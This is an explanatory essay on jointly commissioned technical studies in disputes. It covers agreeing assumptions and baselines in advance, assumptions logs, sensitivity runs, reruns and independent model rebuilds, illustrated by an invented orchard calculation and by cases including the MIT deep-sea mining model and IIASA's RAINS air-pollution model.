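# Agreeing assumptions in advance and rerunning shared models in jointly commissioned technical studies

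## What a joint study is and why its assumptions are settled first

A jointly commissioned study is a technical inquiry that the opposed sides of a dispute, a negotiation or a regulatory decision order together. They agree what the experts should find out, choose the experts, settle the data and assumptions, receive the results at the same time and interpret them together. Mediators call this *joint fact-finding*. Between 2013 and 2017, for example, nomadic herders in Mongolia disagreed with the Oyu Tolgoi copper and gold mine about its effects on local rivers, a spring and the herders' livelihoods. The parties negotiated the experts' terms of reference, picked the experts together and signed final agreements in May 2017, according to *Joint Fact-Finding*, a guide from the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, the office that handles complaints about projects of the World Bank Group's private-sector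 arms.

*A User's Guide to Effective Joint Fact Finding* (Adler, 2014) lists "technical advisory groups", "stakeholder panels" and "independent review panels" among the names for joint studies. These names don't establish that a study is joint, since one side can convene a panel alone and use any of them.

Joint fact-finding grew out of American work on mediating public disputes. In *Mediating science-intensive policy disputes*, Ozawa and Susskind (1985) called the adversarial way agencies and courts usually handle such disputes "less than ideal" for understanding scientific evidence, and proposed mediation instead. They also warned that disputes about science usually come with disputes about who gains and who loses. Lawrence Susskind, a planning professor at MIT, founded the Consensus Building Institute, a mediation organisation, in 1993. Water Diplomacy, a blog on water conflicts, cites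 John Ehrmann and Barbara Stinson, who wrote about the technique in 1999, for the point that working on facts together can build trust between parties with a long history of mistrust.

An alternative proposal, the "science court", would have settled technical disputes between biased experts in something like a trial. Mazur, who was involved, recalls in *The Science Court* that the name caused trouble and that the idea became too controversial to succeed.

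Much of this literature comes from people who mediate for a living. Gamman, McCreary and Brooks (2001) described a decade's practice at the mediation firm CONCUR in *Refining and testing joint fact-finding for environmental dispute resolution*, which they subtitled "Ten years of success". Their testimony is useful, but they sell the service. Ozawa (1988), by contrast, compared consensual procedures with conventional decision making in *Consensual Procedures and the Role of Science in Public Decision Making*, and concluded that they change how advocates use scientific argument.

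### One small calculation and its vocabulary

A technical study often rests on a model, a rule that turns inputs into an output. Take an invented case. A fruit company wants to plant an orchard on land where a village now grazes animals, and the two sides want to know what the orchard would be worth in a year. Their model has one line:

net value = output × price − cost

With 100 tonnes of fruit, a price of 50 a tonne and a cost of 3,000, the model gives 100 × 50 − 3,000 = 2,000.

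*Data* are values that somebody has measured or recorded. The cost counts as data if it comes from signed contracts. An *assumption* is a value that the parties adopt because they cannot observe it, such as next year's price. The two are often mixed. A neighbouring orchard's yield of 100 tonnes is data, but the claim that this land will yield the same is an assumption. A careful study lists it separately in an *assumptions log*, a dated list of every input and assumption that gives its value or range, source and owner, and shows whether the parties have agreed it.

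The *baseline* is what would happen without the action under study, and the parties measure the action's effect against it. If the village would otherwise earn 500 from grazing, the orchard adds 2,000 − 500 = 1,500. If the pasture is failing and would earn only 200, the orchard adds 1,800, which is a fifth more, even though the figures for the orchard itself are the same.

A *model specification* is the written statement of the model's equations, inputs, allowed settings, outputs and version. Even the one-line model needs one, because "price" could mean what the grower receives at the farm gate or what the shopper pays. Once the parties have settled such points, they can keep a *frozen version*, a copy of the model and its data that they agree not to change without a recorded decision.

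Putting one set of inputs through the model is called a *run*. A *sensitivity run* changes one assumption to show how far the result moves. For example, the net value falls to 1,000 at a price of 40 and to zero at 30. The parties can also use these runs to see which assumptions are most worth arguing about.

In a *rerun*, someone other than the first user runs the same model again to check whether the stated inputs give the stated result. If the village's adviser enters 100, 50 and 3,000 and gets 1,800 instead of the stated result, something in the reported calculation is wrong, perhaps a mistyped cost or an undisclosed setting.

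But suppose the company forgot 400 a year for transport. The adviser's rerun will give 2,000 again, because it uses the same inputs. An *independent rebuild*, in which a second modeller writes a new model without using the first model's code, is more likely to find the omission. The second modeller can work from the specification or from the problem itself. A rebuild from a specification that omits transport will probably omit it too, while someone who starts from the question "what does it cost to grow and sell this fruit?" may notice the gap and arrive at 1,600. If the second modeller also forgets transport, the two results will agree but both will be wrong, which is called a *shared error*.

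### Four ways to get technical evidence into a dispute

The Consensus Building Institute (2007) sorted the options for science-heavy disputes into further research or outside advice, institutional routes such as agencies and courts, and a collaborative route, which included only joint fact-finding. Four arrangements matter most when the dispute depends on a calculation.

In a dispute, each party by default commissions its own study. The company's consultant assumes a price of 60 and reports a net value of 3,000. The village's consultant assumes 35 and reports 500. They used the same formula, yield and cost, but a council member reading the two reports sees only that the experts differ by a factor of six. *Joint Fact-Finding*, from the MIT Science Impact Collaborative, describes how each party uses the data that suits its position and discounts the rest. Karl, Susskind and Wallace (2007),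 in *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe*, add that scientists who read the same data differently cancel each other out. They describe the same pattern in Philadelphia in 1739. Residents petitioned against tanneries that dumped waste into Dock Creek, and Benjamin Franklin wrote about the health risks. The industry's experts answered that a more scientific plan and self-regulation would solve the problem.

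One advantage of rival studies is that each side has a strong reason to look for the other's mistakes. A joint study needs some other source of that scrutiny.

In a second arrangement, the decision-maker appoints the expert. Common-law courts traditionally rely on the parties' experts and civil-law courts on experts the court appoints. International arbitration combines the two, according to Mondaq's *Expert evidence in construction disputes*. The International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020) let a tribunal, after consulting the parties, appoint an independent expert and decide what to ask in the terms of reference. American federal judges have a similar power but seldom use it. The Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts, asked them why and traced much of the unease to the difficulty of accommodating such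 experts in court.

Under England's *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, when two or more parties want to submit expert evidence on an issue, the court may direct that only one expert give it. The parties who wanted the evidence become the "instructing parties" of this single joint expert. This arrangement is close to a joint study, except that a judge may have ordered the parties to share the expert.

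In the third arrangement, each party keeps its expert, and the experts meet and write down where they agree. The International Bar Association's rules allow a tribunal to order such a meeting, and the experts must then record what they agree on, what they still dispute and why. The Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, recommends a schedule with one row per issue and columns for the agreed ground and each expert's objections. Its most useful suggestion is for experts who cannot agree on a method "to agree figures as figures". The village's expert still maintains that 35 is the right price, but signs a statement that 3,000 is the correct result if the tribunal prefers 60, so the council member now knows that the whole dispute is about the price.

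But a joint statement often comes late, when the experts are already working under their clients' instructions. AILA (2019), the Australian insurance law association, observes that experts with different instructions are unlikely to find further agreement by writing a joint report. If one client has told its expert to assume 60 and the other has told its expert to assume 35, two honest experts can discuss the matter at length and still disagree. It may also be unclear whether an agreement between the experts binds the parties who hired them. The Academy of Experts advises settling this before the experts meet.

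The parties to a joint study reach their own agreement before the work begins. Sharing an expert's report is not enough to make a study joint. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman describes a confidential case about industrial noise in which the parties let one side choose the expert because they thought it simpler, and assumed the expert would be independent. Neither side was satisfied with the objectivity or quality of the work, so they started again, proposed several candidates and chose a team together. The company still paid, on the condition that the process was transparent and the payment did not compromise the experts' independence.

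### Why agree before there is a result

Suppose the village will lease the land if the orchard's net value reaches 1,500, and the model has given a value of 2,000. Everybody can now work out that the project passes if the assumed fruit price is 45 or more and fails if it is lower. An opponent of the orchard has a reason to favor an estimate of 44, and the company has a reason to concede nothing below 45. The two sides are still discussing fruit prices, but the price they settle on will now decide whether the village leases the land.

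Two months earlier, before anyone had the yield or the cost, the parties knew from the formula that a higher price would favour the company. They could not know at what price the answer would change between yes and no, or whether that price would be near the ones they were discussing. It was easier then to ask what the market records supported. In a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, the parties may not even know whether overestimating or underestimating an input would help them.

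Even experts acting in good faith can become entrenched. The Academy of Experts describes a trend for courts and tribunals to have experts meet before they write their reports, because those who work separately commit themselves to a conclusion, become polarised and are less willing to modify their views. It gives computer modelling as an example of when an early meeting is useful. Finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate stresses in a structure, is expensive, so the experts should discuss the program and the input assumptions before anyone pays for it. For simpler disputes, such as a rent review, the academy thinks the older practice of writing reports first may be more useful, because it gives the experts something definite to discuss.

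Early agreement on assumptions gives less protection if one party has already calculated the results. A company with its own modellers can run the orchard calculation privately before the first meeting and arrive knowing exactly which price it needs. The village would then have to negotiate without knowing how the price affects the result. An early meeting between experts helps somewhat because it reveals differences in the information and documents each has received, but a party that has already run the calculation will still know the result.

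### The danger of locking in a mistake

The main objection to agreeing early is that people have to commit themselves when they know least. Suppose the parties agree on a price of 50 in March, and in June the region's largest buyer closes and the price drops to 35. If they keep to the agreed price, the model still gives 2,000, which none of them believes. At the new price it would give 500.

Parties also agree to things early because they have not thought about them. Karl and colleagues describe the Northern Oxford County Coalition, which formed in Maine in 1994 after allegations that a paper mill had caused a cancer cluster in four towns. Its members signed the ground rules with little discussion because they wanted to get to the real issues. After a year of meetings, they had to revise the rules, adding a time-out for domineering participants and a list of disagreements where the group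 could record a contentious point and move on. They also had to revise their goals and timelines, which had been too optimistic.

The usual answer to the objection is to agree on a way to change the assumptions and to record each change. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman notes that the experts' terms of reference may need revising by mutual agreement if the parties learn something new or circumstances shift, and suggests that the original document allow for this. In the orchard case, the log would show the old and new prices, the date, the reason and who agreed, and the experts would run the model at both prices. From the date, a later reader could tell whether the parties changed the price before or after they saw the 2,000. For plain calculation errors, the parties can add a *correction window*, a period after the result comes out in which either of them may ask the experts to fix such an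 error.

Requiring mutual agreement to correct a mistake gives a veto to the party the mistake favours, and once the result is out, that party knows it benefits. If the company refuses to move from a price of 50, the recorded procedure fails. The parties could then agree on two values. The Academy of Experts allows for this when it says that experts may settle on alternative assumptions. The orchard report would give 2,000 at a price of 50 and 500 at a price of 35. The parties would still disagree, but the decision-maker could see what they disagree about and how much it affects the result.

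### The question, the method and what follows

Parties can agree on the question and the method without agreeing on what the answer will lead to. RESOLVE's *Joint fact finding builds consensus makes partners out of adversaries* distinguishes what information the parties need, who will gather and interpret it and how, and how it will connect to the decision. For the orchard, the question is what it is worth, the method is the one-line formula, and the consequence is "we lease the land at 1,500 or more". A village can accept the question and the formula without committing to anything about the lease.

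Before joint fact-finding starts, the parties need some understanding of how they will use the findings. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman has seen trouble when a study was inconclusive and nobody had agreed what to do in that case, and when one party ignored results it disliked. The findings need not have automatic consequences. Adler insists that the procedure informs legislators, courts and regulators and does not replace them.

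Karl and colleagues describe a flood-control dispute on the Guadalupe River in California in which public agencies and environmental groups that had threatened to sue agreed at the outset on the criteria any plan had to meet. These included at least as much flood protection as the existing strategy and compliance with the relevant laws. A technical subcommittee compared the alternatives and reported within seven months. The group then applied its criteria and reached consensus on a plan.

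The coalition in Maine had a harder time. After some trouble over undisclosed interests, its technical subcommittee agreed on an epidemiologist, who outlined the questions a study could address. The members did not realize until then that some of them wanted to know whether cancer rates in the four towns differed from those elsewhere in the state, while others wanted to know what caused the cancers. The coalition chose to study the rates. When the epidemiologist finished, the members could not agree on what his study meant, and neither could the peer reviewers they turned to. The technical subcommittee issued its report with the support of nine of its ten members, and the tenth sent a letter explaining his concerns. The coalition never confirmed or refuted the existence of a cancer cluster, but its work led to free annual health screening and subsidies for detecting and reducing radon in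 homes.

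## Commissioning the study

People who commission a study together have to decide who writes the questions, who picks the modellers, who pays them, who sees the drafts, how binding the result is and what happens if somebody leaves. The coalition in Maine had already agreed on its epidemiologist when its members found they wanted different things from him. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman offers advice on these choices to parties who join a study voluntarily. English judges can order parties to share an expert under *Part 35 Experts and Assessors* (2017), the part of the civil procedure rules on expert evidence.

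### Who writes the questions

In the orchard dispute, the company might ask what the orchard would be worth in a year. The answer is 2,000, whoever receives the money. The village may care more about whether it will be better off. If the lease pays the village 300 a year and the village gives up 500 from grazing, it loses 200. A modeller who answers only the company's question won't report that loss.

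The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman suggests that the parties draft the questions, since they know what is in dispute, and that the experts use their knowledge to tell them which ones cannot be answered. It also describes several levels of involvement for the parties, from being presented with specialists' research, to choosing the researcher, to also framing the questions, to working alongside the experts. The office expects trust to grow with involvement, but it takes this scale from a consultant's presentation and gives no measurements. It accepts that some parties will prefer to do less because participation takes time.

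A study may fail to answer even a well-framed question. Between 2009 and 2012, the office ran a study of chronic kidney disease among workers at a Nicaraguan sugar company, on behalf of the company and local people. The parties considered proposals from nine institutions and chose Boston University School of Public Health. Its scientists could not identify the cause, and the parties learned that finding it would require new research. The scientists did flag heat stress and dehydration as risk factors, and the company changed its work practices.

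In an English case with a single joint expert, any of the parties sharing the expert may send instructions if they copy in the others at the same time, so two parties could send incompatible letters. To avoid this, the Expert Witness Institute (EWI) advises all parties in medical negligence cases to sign one letter. The expert's report must also state the substance of all material instructions, including spoken ones, which discourages private instructions by telephone. A single letter can still leave out something important, such as the baseline, which later caused trouble for the consultants on the Nile dam studies.

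### Who picks the modellers

When one party alone chooses the expert, the other may reject the work, as both did in the noise dispute described earlier. Joint selection gives each party a veto, so the parties need a way to break a deadlock. In English courts, if the parties cannot agree on an expert, the judge may choose one from a list they have prepared or order another method of selection.

The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman advises parties to agree on the expertise they need and on a procedure for nominating and shortlisting candidates. A requirement that the modeller have experience of fruit markets, for example, is easier to agree on before anyone knows that it would rule out the company's preferred candidate. The office suggests asking advocacy groups, development agencies, research institutions and industry associations for names.

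The parties may also doubt that one expert is enough. Under *Practice Direction 35*, which supplements the English rules, a judge considering a single joint expert looks at the amount in dispute, its importance to the parties, the complexity of the issue, and whether the field is well established or likely to produce a range of opinion. An expert who belongs to one school of thought may present its view as the whole field's, so the expert must summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for preferring one. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman also lets the parties' own experts do the work together if both parties have the necessary expertise.

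In Albania, where residents thought an oil company's drilling might be causing earthquakes, the company appointed the expert. But it had also agreed to install two seismometers near the oilfield, and a national institute publishes reports of the data. The government also used the instruments in its own study, so people who distrusted the company's expert had other evidence to consult.

### Who pays, and through whom

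Suppose the orchard study costs 3,000 and the parties split the bill equally. The village's share is 1,500, or three years of its income from grazing. The company may barely notice the same amount. Equal payment gives both sides an equal claim on the expert, but it can keep the poorer side from commissioning a study.

In some of the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman's cases the company paid the full cost, while in others the parties shared it, with contributions from government agencies, industry associations, international organisations, civil society groups or foundations. The office suggests agreeing early on whether to pay the experts directly or through an intermediary organisation. An intermediary can help a good deal if it holds the whole fee from the start, because a company that dislikes the first draft can't delay the next payment.

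English judges can provide the same protection by capping the expert's fee and ordering the parties to pay the money into court before the expert starts. Unless the judge directs otherwise, the parties are "jointly and severally liable", so the expert can demand the full fee from any one of them. This protects the expert if the village runs out of money, but the village could have to pay the whole 3,000 if the company refuses to pay.

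### Who sees drafts

The reason to show the parties drafts is that they know things the experts don't. The company's accountant may notice that the modellers have used last year's freight rate. In Nicaragua, the scientists gave their draft reports to the parties for comment and regularly visited the wider group of complainants to explain their findings.

Each party can see from a draft with results whether the findings favor it, so the parties may prefer to comment on the data and method before the experts run the model. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman recommends agreeing beforehand on how many drafts the parties will review and how they will comment.

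The English procedure allows less back-and-forth. A party may put written questions to the expert only once, within 28 days of receiving the report, and only to clarify it. The judge or the other party can allow more. The other party gets a copy of the questions, and the answers become part of the report.

### Whether the result binds, and what happens if someone leaves

A binding result stops the losing party from ignoring it, but it also gives each party more reason to fight over the questions and the choice of expert, and it makes any mistake more harmful. The parties can make only the expert's figure binding and leave the lease open. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman asks parties to settle beforehand whether findings are final or open to appeal. In England, an agreement that experts reach in a court-ordered discussion binds the parties only if they expressly agree to be bound by it.

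A party to a voluntary study can usually leave, and it will be most tempted to do so when the results look bad. If a party leaves one of the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman's mediations, or the parties fail to agree, the case passes to the office's compliance side, so a company that leaves still has to deal with the office. In an English court, a party that dislikes the joint expert needs the judge's permission to bring another.

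Without an institution of this kind behind the study, the terms of reference have to cover what happens if one party withdraws. They should set out who keeps the data and the model, who pays for work already done and whether the remaining party may publish. Otherwise, the company could end the orchard study by withdrawing its sales records the week before the report is due.

### The MIT ocean mining model

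Parties can also adopt an existing model instead of commissioning one together. Delegations did this in the late 1970s at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, where more than 150 nations negotiated rules for the oceans. The model's builders had not intended it for the delegations.

By 1977 the delegations had settled many issues in principle, but the developing countries would not commit to the rest without a deal on mining the deep ocean floor. Lumps of ore there, called nodules, contain nickel, copper and cobalt. A negotiating group under Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador, had to decide what mining companies would pay to a new international seabed authority. Developing countries expected large profits and wanted high payments, while industrialised countries worried that the mines would barely be profitable and wanted lower ones.

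Lance Antrim, one of the model's builders, tells its history in a chapter of *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution* (Nyhart, ed., 1985). The model grew out of a course in law and engineering sponsored by MIT and Harvard Law School, and began as part of a graduate thesis on how regulation affects mining companies' investment decisions. There was no research budget, and one calculation took more than a day by hand. NOAA, the American ocean agency, then paid MIT to expand the model and put it on a computer. J. D. Nyhart, an MIT professor, led the group, which published the model in March 1978. The model was meant to help the United States government regulate American mining companies.

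The model combined the costs of an imaginary mining operation with its metal sales, taxes and payments to the authority. Its main output was the *internal rate of return*, roughly the yearly interest that the project earns on the money put into it. Formally, it is the rate r at which the project's yearly cash flows, discounted to the present, add up to zero:

sum over all years t of (cash flow in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t = 0

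In the baseline case in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling 1978), an operation handling three million tons of nodules a year would need about $560 million before it had anything to sell, and would return 18.14 percent. With a quarter less revenue, the return fell to 9.51 percent. Delegations that disagreed about metal prices could therefore rerun the same model with different prices to see how much of their dispute came from the prices.

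### Why opposing delegations used it

James Sebenius, an economist at the US Commerce Department, saw an early draft and recognised that the model could compare complicated tax proposals. The head of the American delegation, Elliot Richardson, later recommended it to the conference. Koh needed a way to move the group forward, and in late 1978 the MIT team presented the model at a Saturday workshop hosted by the Neptune Group, made up of church organisations that helped the negotiations progress. The organisers held the workshop away from the United Nations grounds so that nobody would think the conference had accepted the model.

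Representatives of the European mining industry attacked the model at the workshop. According to Antrim, they did so partly because they were worried about an independent source of information on their business. Their criticism, and the MIT team's answers to it, helped convince developing countries that this American model would not be biased against them. Jens Evensen, a Norwegian negotiator whom the developing countries respected, then asked for an analysis of his own proposal. When he heard the results, he thanked the team and said he would use them to revise the proposal.

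The delegations also had practical reasons to use the model. Earlier estimates had relied on combined company figures that outsiders could not check. The MIT team published its assumptions, listed starting values for almost 200 variables, and based most of its cost estimates on known equipment and standard engineering methods. Doelling reported that the team had developed more than 75 percent of the cost estimates independently of the four mining consortia, although their representatives had reviewed drafts.

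In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) examined four negotiations that used models and identified another advantage of using them. Negotiators could leave an entrenched position by letting a credible model "convince" them, without "conceding" to an opponent. A delegate who has to explain a retreat to his government will find it much easier to say that a model convinced him than that he conceded.

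### What changed, and what critics said

The model helped negotiators find a trade in the timing of payments. The developing countries cared about the total a mine would pay over its life, while the mining countries cared more about keeping income high in the early years. For an investor who discounts at 15 percent a year, $100 million due in year 6 costs about $43 million today, and the same sum due in year 20 costs about $6 million. Moving payments to later years could therefore raise the total while reducing the investor's return by less.

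By late 1978, Evensen and Koh had proposals that reduced mining profits much less than India's earlier ones and brought the authority more money than the industrialised countries had offered. In 1979, the American delegation tested a later draft on 14 scenarios and argued that it took too much from barely profitable mines. Koh's experts then tried scores of compromises. They settled on a royalty of 2 percent of sales, rising to 4 percent once a mine had recovered its investment with interest, and a share of profits that rose with the mine's profitability. Over its life, a mine would pay $429 million in one of the poorer scenarios, reducing its return from 9.8 to 8.6 percent, and $1,964 million in the best scenario, reducing its return from 26.6 to 23.9 percent.

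These terms survived three more years of negotiation. When the United States later reviewed the whole convention and listed the changes it wanted, the financial terms weren't on the list. The wider disagreement continued. According to Koh's outline of the conference, the United States asked for a recorded vote at the final session, and the result was 130 in favour and 4 against, with 17 abstentions.

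It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the model. Antrim and Sebenius both thought it helped, but Antrim built it and Sebenius became a consultant to the MIT group. Koh's group had also spent its first year learning about the economics of mining. The industrialised countries began to soften their position in early 1978, months before the workshop, but the MIT team was already working with the American delegation by then, so the model may have influenced the Americans first.

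Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the conference's committee on the seabed, disliked the growing use of such models. In 1978 he complained that delegates were adopting calculations based on "fictitious data" and had become "mere spectators" at a contest between experts. He had a point about the data. Nobody had yet run a commercial mine of this kind, so the model's costs could be badly wrong even though the delegations had agreed to use it. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982) put the gross investment for an operation of the same size at almost $1.5 billion in 1980 dollars, compared with MIT's figure of $560 million in 1976 dollars. Inflation alone could explain the gap only if prices had risen more than two and a half times in four years, though the two studies may also have counted different things.

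### When one side has more experts

Joint studies may favour the party with more money and expertise, which can suggest more candidates, read the model's code and notice which assumptions matter. A joint study may even leave the weaker party worse off than rival studies would. A village could dismiss a company's own report as biased, but would find it harder to dismiss a joint report that it had endorsed.

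The Law of the Sea case gives the objection some support. The American government had paid for the model and used it before other delegations could. Members of the MIT team joined the American delegation and maintained a smaller version of the model on an Apple II computer at the conference. American funding continued afterwards, and MIT Sea Grant (1984) lists the State Department among the funders of a later report.

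The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman recommends training and extra support for people without technical knowledge. It also suggests a "resource person" whom both sides trust, such as a science teacher, an academic or a civil servant, to explain the work. This person can tell the village what a discount rate is, but may lose the company's trust by advising the village to reject the proposed one, so the village needs its own adviser for that. If only the company has money, it can pay the adviser through an intermediary, as it can the experts.

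A party may also be at a disadvantage because its opponent holds the records. English judges can order the better-informed party to write down the information and hand it over, with enough detail about the underlying tests and assumptions for the other side to interpret it. A village in that position would still need someone who can understand the document.

A neutral chair can help by slowing down the stronger side and teaching everyone else. Koh began by educating himself and his group about mining, but he also had to make the negotiation small enough to finish. He moved the work from a meeting of about 140 delegations to a group of about 30 experts, and then to four negotiators, with Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan representing the developing countries opposite the United States. Most delegations had to rely on others to understand the calculations, which was close to what Engo had complained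 about.

Delegations at this conference had more equal access to the model than its origins would suggest. Any delegation could read the report, question the team and ask for a run of its own proposal. When former MIT team members analysed a Norwegian proposal in 1979, they circulated the results in their own names and without interpretation. The American delegation also agreed that the results of Koh's trial compromises would go only to Koh's group. Even so, a delegation that wanted to test a fallback position on the Apple II had to show it to people who worked for the other side. The delegation would have been safer with its own copy of the model and someone who knew how to run it. The same issue comes up with utilities' models in electricity planning.

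### Whether joint studies settle disputes

Most lawsuits settle. In an introduction to one part of Nyhart's collection, Francis McGovern, a visiting law professor, put the share at 92 percent of all cases filed. So an agreement reached after a joint study is weak evidence that the study produced it. A fair test would compare similar disputes with and without a joint study.

The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman's cases do not provide this comparison. The parties in Mongolia and in the noise dispute signed agreements after their studies, and those in Nicaragua kept working together although the scientists had not found the cause of the disease. But the office chose these examples from its own work, and the parties had volunteered. It also advises using joint fact-finding when the parties are willing to collaborate and can find experts they both trust. Such parties might well have settled without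 a study.

English courts have tried to learn whether changing how experts give evidence saves time. *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016), from the Civil Justice Council, surveyed judges, lawyers and expert witnesses about hearings in which experts testify together. It cites a judge who heard three experts this way in a dispute over a disabled child's care. He wrote that evidence which might have been expected to take two days took four hours. This is one judge's estimate from one hearing, and it doesn't show whether sharing an expert would have led the parties to settle.

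## Agreeing the data, the assumptions and the baseline

Once the parties have hired their modellers, they have to agree on what goes into the model. A large model may have thousands of inputs, and parties who argue about each in turn will run out of time before they reach the ones that matter. Instead, they can list every input in the assumptions log, use an early version of the model to find out which inputs change the result most, and negotiate those first. If they still disagree about an input, the modellers run the model with each side's value as a named alternative.

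### Ranking the inputs by their effect

The orchard company and the village might start with this log, dated 3 March:

| Input | Value | Range | Source | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 tonnes | 95 to 105 | Neighbouring orchard's harvest records | Company's agronomist | Agreed |
| Price | 50 a tonne | 40 to 60 | Ten years of market records | Village's adviser | Disputed |
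| Cost | 3,000 | 2,900 to 3,100 | Signed contracts | Company's accountant | Agreed |

The owner is the person who answers questions about an entry and keeps it up to date.

The modellers then move one input at a time from the bottom of its range to the top and hold the others fixed. The orchard is worth 95 × 50 − 3,000 = 1,750 with an output of 95 tonnes and 2,250 with 105 tonnes, a difference of 500. Raising the price increases the value from 1,000 to 3,000, a difference of 2,000. Raising the cost reduces the value from 2,100 to 1,900, a difference of only 200. The parties should therefore discuss price first, because it affects the result most.

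If the village will lease the land at a net value of 1,500, the parties may be able to skip some arguments. At a price of 50, the lowest output and the highest cost together give 95 × 50 − 3,100 = 1,650, so the orchard passes whichever party is right about output and cost. At a price of 46, the orchard passes with the central values (1,600) but fails with the pessimistic ones (1,270). Changing one input at a time doesn't show how the inputs combine, so the modellers should repeat the runs after the parties settle the price.

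The ranking also depends on the ranges chosen. A company that would rather not discuss price could propose a range of 49 to 51, and price would then move the result by 200, no more than cost does. The parties should ask where each range comes from. For price, the lowest and highest values of the past ten years would be a reasonable basis.

Sensitivity runs seem to conflict with the advice to settle assumptions before anyone has a result. The modellers can reduce the conflict by reporting only how far each input moves the result. Price moves it by 100 × 20 = 2,000 whatever the cost is, so the village can learn that price matters most without learning whether the orchard passes. The modellers can keep the result to themselves for longer with a big model than with a one-line model, which anyone can work out once they know the cost.

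If the parties still disagree about the price, the modellers can run the model with both values and label the results "village price" and "company price". This is practical for only a few disputed inputs, because each input with two values doubles the number of combinations. Three such inputs need 8 runs and ten need 1,024.

### National data in a European model

European governments have long used a shared model to negotiate over cross-border air pollution. In the late 1990s, the members of a convention under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) were working on what became the Gothenburg Protocol, which set national ceilings for four pollutants. They used RAINS, a model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna.

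For each country, RAINS multiplies the amount of each activity, such as burning coal or keeping cows, by an *emission factor*, the pollution per unit of activity. It then estimates where the wind carries the pollution and compares what lands in each place with the *critical load*, the most that ecosystems there can tolerate. Finally, it finds the cheapest set of cuts across Europe that meets a chosen set of environmental targets.

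Much of the data came from the governments whose emissions the protocol would limit. UNECE's *Integrated Assessment Modelling* (1998) describes how IIASA put together energy forecasts for 2010, covering 22 fuels in six sectors. For the European Community, IIASA used the European Commission's forecast, except for ten countries that had sent their own. Italy sent one too, but IIASA could not use it because of inconsistencies. For the rest of Europe, IIASA used what governments had submitted to the United Nations, filled gaps with a simple projection, and changed four countries' forecasts after comments from their experts.

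UNECE printed the countries' own emission figures beside IIASA's, so that everyone could see where they differed. For 1990, Norway reported 222,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and IIASA estimated 220,000. Belarus reported 4,000 tonnes of ammonia, while IIASA estimated 219,000. IIASA adopted national data when the country had documented them well.

Even a well-documented figure may be wrong. Juan Carlos di Primio pointed out in *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* (1996) that nobody can be sure of reported emissions without continuously measuring every source. Monitoring stations provided a rough check by showing that rain across Europe was slowly becoming less acidic as reported emissions fell. A figure marked "agreed" in a log is one that the parties accept but may not have verified.

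The negotiators chose the baseline themselves. Their reference scenario showed emissions in 2010 under the laws already in force. Some Community countries planned to cut emissions further than the law required, and IIASA used those plans for them because the Community's members had said they preferred that starting point.

### Scenario G5/2

In January 1999, the negotiators adopted one RAINS scenario, G5/2, as their guide. One of its targets was to eliminate 95 percent of the acid that ecosystems received beyond what they could tolerate. The targets for other kinds of damage were less strict, such as 60 percent for excess nitrogen.

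The negotiators recorded that adopting G5/2 "did not bind the Parties to the ambition level" or to any emission ceilings. A country could therefore use G5/2 as a common reference and still oppose the ceiling that the scenario implied for it.

They also asked how much the scenario depended on its inputs. IIASA first updated the data. For example, it revised emission factors for off-road machinery and ships after detailed talks with French experts, and it corrected data on volatile organic compounds (VOCs) for five countries. With the new data, G5/2 would cost 8.5 billion euros a year. A full uncertainty analysis would have taken years of computing, so IIASA changed one input at a time. UNECE's *Integrated Assessment Modelling* (1999) reports the results. With energy use closer to the climate targets that governments had just accepted in Kyoto, the cost fell by about 45 percent. With 10 percent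 fewer livestock it fell by 27 percent, and with revised critical loads for Slovakia it fell by about 3 percent.

Of the inputs, energy had the largest effect on cost, but the governments were negotiating about emissions. With the Kyoto energy figures, Europe's optimal sulphur emissions were only 3 percent lower, its nitrogen oxides 6 percent lower and its ammonia 2 percent higher. An input's effect can vary widely between a model's outputs, so parties should rank inputs by their effect on what they are negotiating.

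Europe-wide totals can also hide large changes for single countries. Slovak experts revised their critical loads after the data were officially approved in August 1998. IIASA kept the approved data in G5/2 and ran the revision separately. The revision produced a saving of only 3 percent across Europe, but it lowered Poland's required cut in sulphur from 76 to 65 percent, and Denmark would have had to cut more to compensate. A Polish negotiator would have ranked this input near the top. It would be sensible to rank the inputs once for the total and once for each party.

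IIASA tested objections to the method in the same way. A Belgian expert complained that some countries faced far higher costs than others for their last tonne of cuts, so IIASA reran the model with a limit on the cost per tonne. Total cost fell by 9 percent if the environmental targets could be missed, but rose by almost 40 percent if they had to be met through further cuts elsewhere. Offsetting Belgium's extra 17,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, emitted close to the area with the worst ozone, required cuts of 419,000 tonnes in more distant places.

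A French expert made a broader objection. He found simulating different policies with RAINS enlightening, but doubted the "optimal" answers and thought the targets were arbitrary and too strict given the uncertainties. Several experts replied that some of his evidence was out of date and that uncertainty was no reason to postpone necessary measures. They proposed reviewing any decision within about five years. No sensitivity run could have settled this disagreement, because it was partly about how much certainty a government needs before it acts.

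### A second model with the same cost curves

Imperial College London checked some of this work with its own model, the Abatement Strategies Assessment Model (ASAM). With the revised Slovak data, ASAM gave a saving of 0.3 billion euros a year. IIASA's saving was 3 percent of 8.5 billion euros, or about 0.26 billion, so the two results were close.

But Imperial had updated ASAM in December 1998 with IIASA's *cost curves*, which give the cost of cutting each further tonne of emissions in a country. The agreement is some evidence that both models calculated the cheapest solution correctly from those costs, but not that the costs were right, because any mistake in IIASA's curves would have affected both models.

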